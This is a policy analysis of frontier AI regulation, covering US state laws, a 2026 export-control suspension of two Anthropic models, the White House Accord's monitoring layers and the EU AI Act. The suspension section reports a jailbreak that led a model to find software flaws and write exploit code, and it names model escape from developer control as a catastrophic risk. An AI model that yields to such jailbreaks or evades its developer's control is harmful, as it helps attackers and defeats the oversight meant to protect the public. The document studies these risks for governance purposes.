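# Government consultation on frontier AI developers' plans to mitigate catastrophic risk

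## What the duty would add to existing frontier AI laws

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, because such models could cause, or help people cause, harm on a very large scale. Three US states have passed one: California in 2025 (Senate Bill 53, or SB 53), New York in the same year (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, since amended) and Illinois in July 2026 (Senate Bill 315, or SB 315). Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

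All three state laws require the largest developers to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The developer decides what goes into the plan and whether it is good enough. A stronger duty would require a developer to reduce its catastrophic risks according to a plan drawn up with government. Regulators of offshore oil, dangerous drugs, large banks and foreign investment already settle risk plans with firms in various ways, but none of the three state laws provides for this in AI.

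### Frontier models, catastrophic risk and mitigation plans

The three laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a foundation model (trained on broad data, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks) whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. The laws use computing power as a stand-in for capability because a developer knows how much it has used before anyone knows what the model can do. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

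Catastrophic risk has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of three kinds of conduct:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
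- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere does not count, and neither does a fall in share prices.

A mitigation plan sets out which risks a developer has found, what it will do about them and how it will check that this works. The state laws call this plan a "frontier AI framework" and require it to cover ten topics. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that apply above those thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the risks of using the model inside the company, and the security of the model's weights (the numerical parameters set by training, which a thief would need to copy the model). Another topic is how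 the developer itself reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house.

Plans of this kind have become common in AI legislation. The think tank CSIS compared US state bills with foreign approaches in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found four recurring measures: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation.

### What the three state laws require

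Only California's law is fully in effect in December 2026. The table lists a large developer's main duties, based on the statutory texts and the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (registration); January 1, 2028 (plan and audit) |
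| Plan | Developer writes, publishes and follows it | Same, described "in detail" | Same as California |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
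| Official who must find the plan adequate | None | None | None |

The last row takes some checking, because each law gives officials several tasks that come close to judging the plan.

In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and, usually every three months, summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its own models. The Department of Technology advises each year on whether the definitions need updating. The Attorney General can sue over four failures, according to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025): not publishing or sending a "compliant document", making a materially false or misleading statement, not reporting an incident, or not following the developer's own framework. The first is the closest to a test of quality, but a document complies if it addresses the ten topics. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee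 (2025) noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". On a plain reading, a developer can candidly describe weak safeguards without breaking the law but risks a penalty if it promises strong ones and falls short, which gives it a mild incentive to promise less.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is worded a little more firmly than California's law. It requires a plan that explains "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires an explanation of how the developer "approaches" them. The act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks, but it gives the office no power to reject one. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure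 statement on file. This requirement is closer to a licence, but the statement lists names, addresses, owners and contact persons and includes nothing about safety.

Illinois goes furthest, requiring what Latham & Watkins calls the first mandatory third-party audit for large AI developers in US law. The auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted material, but the state receives a redacted report. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must determine whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section that requires a plan. The auditor must also assess internal controls and report any material deviations. A developer that faithfully followed a poor plan could therefore pass.

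The Illinois audit still matters because it will let someone outside the company know whether the company kept its commitments, which no outsider can reliably know in California or New York. But the Illinois law leaves open whether those commitments were adequate.

A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have partly filled that gap. It would require a plan that, if successfully implemented, "would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk", and would forbid a developer to use or deploy a model that posed such a risk. This is a sufficiency test, a legal standard for judging whether a plan is good enough. The bill's section on plans names no official to apply the test before release, so the developer would be the first to decide what is "unreasonable".

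### How good the plans are

The case for leaving plans to developers rests on how little anyone yet knows about the risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench the wrong measures, while waiting may leave people unprotected. The guide argues that SB 53 eases this dilemma by generating evidence. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law lets them design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies then verify the companies' claims.

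SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. It punishes false statements and protects employees who report dangers, but it sets up no procedure for an office to examine a framework or request the test results that support it. Ziosi and colleagues treat much of this as unfinished. They list as open choices which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They also conclude that California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility of AI that fully automates AI research. Their report is well informed but not entirely detached, because one of its writers has since joined the California office that administers the law and another has joined Anthropic, a developer subject to it.

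The most detailed evidence of what developers write on their own comes from SaferAI, a research organisation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one following the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. It used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fell under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Frameworks scored between 0% (no mention) and 100% (the highest possible standard) on each criterion, with firm commitments scoring higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it.

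Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close a good part of the shortfall with measures already in use. The gap between the combined best practices and the median company was widest in governance, at 75% compared with 20%.

The details matter more for a duty to consult than the total scores. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept. Thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Without a stated tolerance, an outsider has no benchmark for the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across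 the industry. Commitments also changed. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds that the final version dropped, and the company's Grok 4 model exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. SB 53 would allow such a change, provided the developer published the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

The benchmark is deliberately aspirational, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company takes 18% of the precautions it should. Stelling and colleagues graded documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. They checked whether a commitment was present but could not tell whether, for example, a threshold was set at a sensible level. SaferAI had also helped to write one of the twelve frameworks, that of the Emirati company G42. The study predates both the start of SB 53 in January 2026 and a new version of Anthropic's policy that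 followed in February. It is therefore evidence about voluntary plans, and whether the legal duty has improved them is still an open question. Even so, the vagueness is a problem for any law that relies on plans, because a regulator cannot enforce a plan that makes no definite commitment.

Americans for Responsible Innovation had already argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient", pointing to companies' own statements that their models posed growing biological risks. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California announced recommendations that would have the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing through training and deployment, and let officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. He had earlier signed SB 813, which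 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. On December 7, 2026, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would rewrite SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarises it as SB 53 with "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement" and a lower computing threshold of 10^25 operations.

### Four degrees of government involvement

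In political debate, people tend to conflate several arrangements that fall between a company merely publishing its plan and a regulator having to approve it. Four of these are notice, consultation, negotiated agreement and acceptance. An imagined case shows how they differ.

Suppose a large developer intends to release a model on April 1. On March 1, its testers find that the model can give people without specialist training expert-level help towards a biological weapon, more than they could get elsewhere. The developer drafts a plan to add a filter for dangerous biological questions, check more strictly who holds an account, and tighten security for the model's weights.

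Under notice, the developer only has to tell government what it is doing, which is roughly the current law in California. The discovery on March 1 does not trigger a reporting deadline, because a "critical safety incident" means that harm has already occurred or that a model has deceived its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. The developer applies its own framework and must publish a summary of its risk assessment by the time it releases the model. State officials might therefore first read about the capability on April 1. They could learn of it sooner if the developer also uses the model internally and a quarterly summary is due in March, or if a worried employee goes to the Attorney General. Either way, SB 53 gives them no power to stop the release. If the developer promised in its framework to hold back such a model, breaking the promise could cost it up to $1 million, which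 is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to be covered. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois might note the breach at the next annual audit.

Consultation adds an exchange between the developer and the government before the plan is final. No US statute supplies the details, so suppose that one gives the developer five days to report the finding and send its test results and draft safeguards, gives the agency 30 days to comment, and requires the developer to answer the comments in writing. The agency replies that the filter is too easy to get around and asks for a release limited to vetted laboratories. The developer must consider this request and explain its decision, but it may refuse and release the model to everyone in early April, a few days behind schedule, and the government cannot prevent that. The government does gain early knowledge of the capability, time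 to prepare, and a written record that the developer went ahead against advice, which might be important evidence in a later lawsuit.

The value of the exchange depends on the agency's capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point about a proposal for mandatory pre-release testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute observed that the testing requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If an agency had six biologists to examine ten models, consulting it under such a rule would be a formality.

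Under a negotiated agreement, the developer and the agency settle the text together and both sign it. In the imagined case, they might agree on a release to vetted laboratories from April 1, a new round of tests against the filter in May, and general release only if the filter blocks an agreed share of attempts. The developer is then bound by terms it did not write alone, and the agency can act if the developer breaks them. The strength of an agreement depends mostly on what the law allows without one. If the law lets the developer release the model after 30 days of talks, the developer can simply wait, and the arrangement amounts to consultation. If the law forbids release until both sides sign, the agency can block the model by refusing to sign, which is close to requiring its approval.

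Acceptance puts the decision with the regulator. The developer submits its safeguards and must show that they meet a sufficiency test, such as the "unreasonable catastrophic risk" standard in the second Illinois bill. It cannot release the model until the regulator formally decides that they do, so a pending decision blocks release just as a refusal does. The developer can hope to release on April 1, but the actual date depends on how fast the regulator works and how good the evidence is. The developer can present that evidence as a safety case, an established form of structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Acceptance gives the strongest protection against a careless developer, but it also makes the regulator answerable for delaying a safe model or approving an unsafe one.

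A power to halt a model in an emergency differs from all of the four. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could hold such a power even if no official had ever read the developer's plan. The power deals with rare, extreme cases and does not change who decides whether the April safeguards are good enough.

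### Consultation in enacted and pending texts

The duty begins at the second degree. We found no enacted or pending US legislation that requires developers to draw up their mitigation plans "in consultation with" an agency, so there is no sponsor to name or operative wording to examine.

The phrase "in consultation with" is common, so a word search can easily mislead. Illinois's SB 315 requires the state's emergency management agency to set up its reporting system "in consultation with the Attorney General". Representative Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a US House bill, would have the Secretary of Commerce decide which models it covers in consultation with the heads of other agencies. Both provisions concern dealings between officials, and neither text requires a developer to consult anyone about its plan.

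The closest proposal in Congress was a Senate draft under negotiation in September 2026. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that it would create a "duty of care" requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The draft would involve federal courts if the government wanted to block a release. A few days later, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the Commerce Secretary might gain the power to request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

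That would be more than notice, because an official could demand evidence and then contest it. It would still differ from consultation in its timing. A company would design its safeguards alone and defend them when asked, and the government could challenge the plan only after it was finished. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws, so states might not have been free to restore what it left out. These accounts of private negotiations came mostly from unnamed aides and a lobbyist, and the terms may well have changed.

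### Five questions for comparing regimes

No AI statute contains the duty, so evidence on how it might work has to come from related arrangements: informal bargaining between the US government and developers, European law, a federal bill, and older industries where firms and regulators have argued over risk plans for decades. These differ too much to rank on a single scale, but the same five questions apply to each.

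1. Who writes the plan? A firm that holds the pen chooses which risks appear in it, even where a regulator has the last word.
2. Who judges it? The candidates are the firm, a public agency, a court and a verifier, meaning a private body independent of the developer that assesses its plan.
3. By what test? "Reasonable steps" and a numerical limit on residual risk lead to very different arguments, and the state laws supply neither.
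4. What happens if the two sides disagree? The imagined April release turned almost entirely on this.
5. What does the record show? A regime may look strict in its statute and prove lax in use, or the reverse.

The fifth question can hardly be answered yet for the state laws. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, starting in January 2027. New York's first report is due in January 2028, and Illinois's is due by January 2029.

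## How the US government and AI developers negotiated safeguards in 2026

During 2026 the US government tested frontier models before release, influenced who could use them and, in one case, kept two models offline while their developer strengthened its safeguards. The government used voluntary agreements, export control law and White House meetings; Congress had passed no law for this purpose. Much of what officials agreed with the companies is still private.

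### Testing agreements with CAISI

The earliest of these arrangements are agreements that let CAISI test developers' models. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated their terms to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. The newer agreements cover research and the evaluation of models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* records that developers may also provide versions with reduced safeguards or none. Testers can use these versions to measure what a model would do for an attacker who had bypassed its safeguards.

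After testing, as after consultation, the developer still decides what to do about a bad result. Testing also doesn't protect the developer from later government action. In the weeks before Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, its staff worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups, and together they spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, restricted the model.

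### The restriction on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went to the general public with several protections, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen each exchange and block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations for defensive security work, through an invitation-only scheme called Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) reported that earlier that month about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through the scheme. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Because Fable 5 is the same underlying model, only its safeguards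 prevented anyone with an account from using that ability.

Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a "jailbreak". It led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration held that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem. Anthropic considered the problem minor. It found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit, though it had an interest in this result. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer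 Fane. Anthropic also said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, which makes the government's side hard to assess.

Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The Commerce Department can use such a letter to privately notify one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security explains that the department had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo reported that the company had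 less than 90 minutes to comply. Because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone worldwide.

Anthropic complained that the letter lacked specific details of the national security concern. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, which is based on a copy of the letter, the stated reason was a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Lutnick did not mention cybersecurity or the Amazon findings, according to Gizmodo. Anthropic therefore had a formal prohibition but no written description of the defect it was supposed to fix.

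The legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in the department's regulations, allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in certain countries. Neither fits the order easily. The second provision concerns listed countries, while the order covered every foreigner. Both also require an export, but a person who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer without seeing the model's code or weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export.

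The government would probably answer that access gradually gives away the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because existing rules exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software from the controls on release to foreigners within the United States, even though an engineer can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

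Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order set aside. In a June 18 letter, Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) questioned the new use of export powers. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision beforehand and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

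### How access returned, and who decided

The government restored access in two steps. In a letter of June 26, seen by Axios, Lutnick wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that he had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place. He lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an annex and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed barred until June 30, when a second letter withdrew the remaining controls. It returned to users worldwide the next day.

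According to Spencer Fane, the second letter records several commitments by Anthropic. The company agreed to look for security risks and deal with them on its own initiative, to help officials develop standards and procedures for both its existing models and later ones, and to report malicious activity. Commerce may bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

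Anthropic's announcement of the same day is more specific. The company had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked request to an older model, at the cost of refusing more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government:

- earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff assigned to help the testers;
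- prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- dedicated teams and computing power for joint research;
- work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

No public document shows that the two sides agreed on a complete mitigation plan. The letters and the announcement contain parts of one. They identify a risk (the jailbreak), a measure against it (the classifier) and a check (the tests). A fuller text may exist, since Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms of the commitments remain undisclosed. On the day the controls ended, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to meet the department's concerns, especially about access by foreigners. The published remedy does not address users' nationality. If the danger was that foreign intelligence services would use Fable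 5, restoring worldwide access with an additional classifier addresses it only if the underlying concern was the jailbreak.

Lutnick judged the safeguards sufficient. He made the June 26 finding in his own name, and after the second letter he wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". CAISI supplied technical evidence. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, CAISI's view does not explain the decision, because it also applied to the old safeguards, which Commerce had found inadequate. The only known standard is Lutnick's phrase "appropriate safeguards", and he published no criteria for it.

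In effect, Commerce accepted models subject to negotiated promises, and began doing so after the product was on sale. OpenAI meanwhile limited a release at officials' request, without any known order. On June 26 it offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI described this as a "short-term step", and Axios reported that the company considered such reviews unsustainable. OpenAI had seen its rival lose two models two weeks earlier, so it had good reason to agree to the request, which is why Spencer Fane calls the supposedly voluntary system "coercive in practice".

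### The June order and the unpublished August framework

Ten days before the Commerce letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that took the opposite approach. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), ruled out using its provisions on frontier models to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" and gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review with developers. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, a draft had proposed a review window of up to 90 days, but the final order cut this to 30 after industry representatives objected that the longer period would slow releases.

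Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government early access and help choose the trusted partners who receive the model next. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so it leaves out biological weapons and models that escape their developer's control, which the state laws cover. The NSA's threshold determines which models deserve closer review, but the order sets no threshold for whether a model's safeguards are good enough.

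On August 4, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to the resulting framework. The administration does not plan to publish it, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Outsiders know about the framework's contents from press reports and from people who spoke anonymously. The table compares those accounts with the published order.

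| | June order (published) | August framework (as reported) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and a national security risk, with neither term clearly defined |
| Open-weight models (anyone can download the weights) | Not mentioned | Apparently left out |
| Who decides or reviews | The NSA director designates models | Officials from several agencies carry out the review |
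| Length of access | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release |
| Version submitted | Not specified | As close to launch-ready as possible |
| Company's own use during review | Not mentioned | Staff access limited, with the model in a high-security environment |

The limit on staff access in the last row would matter a good deal if the reports are right. Developers often use new models internally for some time before selling them, and the limit would cover that period, which earlier governance proposals tended to neglect. But it would apply only during a review that the developer had chosen to enter. The preference for a nearly finished model also has a drawback, because a developer has less room to redesign its safeguards a few weeks before launch.

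Twenty-eight organisations asked the President on September 9 to release the framework, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that some portions might have to stay confidential, but wanted the standards, requirements, structure and operational details made public. They also argued that Congress could not sensibly write its own rules for frontier AI without seeing the ones already in use.

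### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, Trump and six companies signed a short public document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). The company signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company appears as xAI in some accounts and SpaceX in others. According to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign. Stan also relayed reports that Zuckerberg, whose own company would be subject to the Accord, had proposed it to Trump at a state dinner and then drafted it.

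*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the Accord calls for. The Accord set no dates for them. On December 3, the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, and agreed on the following deadlines.

| Layer | What it should do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as intended), including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from entering systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by December 31, 2026; minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
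| Internal safety team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Formed by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by December 31, 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other layers and oversee repairs | Companies "will aim" for a meeting by January 31, 2027 |

The White House published these dates, and Reuters quoted its statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The sequence is also odd, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to check, and those standards are the company's own.

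The four layers resemble good practice in financial companies, and a real outside audit would go beyond what California or New York requires. The Accord also covers a wider range of risks than the June order, but none of its layers gives an official any part in judging the controls. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the Accord leaves open whether Congress or regulators should eventually turn them into law. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the text states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. The Accord is closer to a joint promise than to government consultation, although the December meeting shows that the White House can press the signatories for dates.

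### Arguments for and against bargaining without a statute

Speed is the clearest advantage. Commerce acted within three days of the release of Fable 5, whereas California's law would have given state officials no power to act. Mayer Brown presents the June letters as the government's use of existing tools against what it saw as a serious threat, leaving room for more tailored rules later. But Commerce moved quickly partly because it skipped checks that might have improved the decision. No other agency reviewed the order, and Anthropic had no chance to show beforehand that weaker models could do the same things. A statute can include an emergency power that works almost as quickly, and the proposed FRONTIER Act would make its own emergency orders the only way to restrict a model.

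Critics sometimes underrate the case for secrecy. Intelligence agencies know things about foreign hackers and unpatched systems that no company does, and a published benchmark could show attackers what a model can do or let developers train for the test. Informal talks let officials use this knowledge without disclosing it. But the September letter asked for much less than the benchmark: the scope of the review, the officials in charge and the steps a developer must follow. These details reveal little to an adversary, and the June order had already made some of this information public. Nolan quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation as saying the framework is a rulebook for protecting the public that "doesn't work" if only tech companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

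Informality also allowed a compromise that a yes-or-no decision would have ruled out. For four days Mythos 5 was available to a list of approved organisations while Fable 5 stayed offline, which gave time to improve the classifier. But such flexibility leaves other developers with little guidance. They know that one jailbreak led to a recall and that one classifier helped to end it, but not how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall or how strong a safeguard must be to lift one. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, warned of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in a post quoted by Paubox.

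Two proposals would narrow this gap. Mayer Brown suggests Commerce could publish a control category with technical thresholds that apply to every developer. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for jailbreak severity. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. A common scale would make arguments like the one in June more precise, but someone would still have to decide what score justifies withdrawing a model. The companies drafting the scale have an interest in setting that score high.

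Smaller and open-weight developers have a different complaint. They fear that customers will come to prefer models with apparent government approval, which these developers may have no way to obtain. One of Nolan's unnamed sources said that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the August framework. One argument for exclusion is that it spares smaller developers a burden, and that officials should concentrate on the few companies at the frontier, as the state laws do with their revenue threshold. That argument is weaker because the federal rules aren't public. A small company can read California's threshold and plan for crossing it, but it can't plan around an unpublished definition. The reported exclusion of open-weight models is also hard to defend on safety grounds, since some of the models that most worry US officials are Chinese open-weight releases, though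 a voluntary American review could hardly reach those in any case.

The lack of an appeal may be the most serious defect. Spencer Fane found no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice or a hearing. The June executive order also creates no legally enforceable rights. A company could challenge an export order in court, as Legion LegalTech did, but a developer that expects to need the same Secretary's goodwill for its next model has a strong reason to settle. Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed it, saying that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who is generally sceptical of AI regulation, objected to a "de facto licensing regime" created in private. Customers were in the weakest position. Commerce imposed and lifted the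 controls through letters to a single company, and businesses that had built products on Fable 5 had no say in the talks and no notice before it became unavailable.

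## Risk plans and binding commitments under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the kind of statute that the United States lacked in June. It requires developers of the most capable models to reduce the risks those models pose, and it lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, intervene through its AI Office. Developers write their own mitigation plans and do not need the Commission to accept them before releasing a model. But if the Commission later finds a serious risk, it can negotiate safeguards with the developer and make them legally binding.

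### The duty in Article 55

Article 55 of the Act places four duties on developers, which the Act calls "providers". They must test their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", whether those risks come from a model's development, sale or use. Finally, they must report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from intruders.

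Systemic risk under the Act is broader than catastrophic risk under the US state laws. As defined in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, it covers risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models that have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the Act presumes that a model is capable enough to fall under these rules if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US states' threshold. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

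Article 55 sets no threshold for how much mitigation is enough, so "mitigate" could mean a modest filter or a decision not to release the model. Developers can show that they have done enough by following a code of practice or by persuading the Commission that they have "alternative adequate means of compliance". Article 55 reserves the presumption of compliance for developers that follow formal European standards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstates the code's protection when it says that regulators will assume that a developer following the code complies with the Act.

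The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, rolled back nothing already in force. It did not change the wording of Articles 55 and 93.

### From the duty to two documents

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety and security chapter with ten commitments. Signing is voluntary. A signatory promises to write a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how the developer manages risk across its models, and a Model Report, which applies the framework to a particular model. The framework resembles the plan that the US state laws require.

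Before each release, a signatory goes through a cycle of four steps:

1. It identifies the model's systemic risks. It must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.
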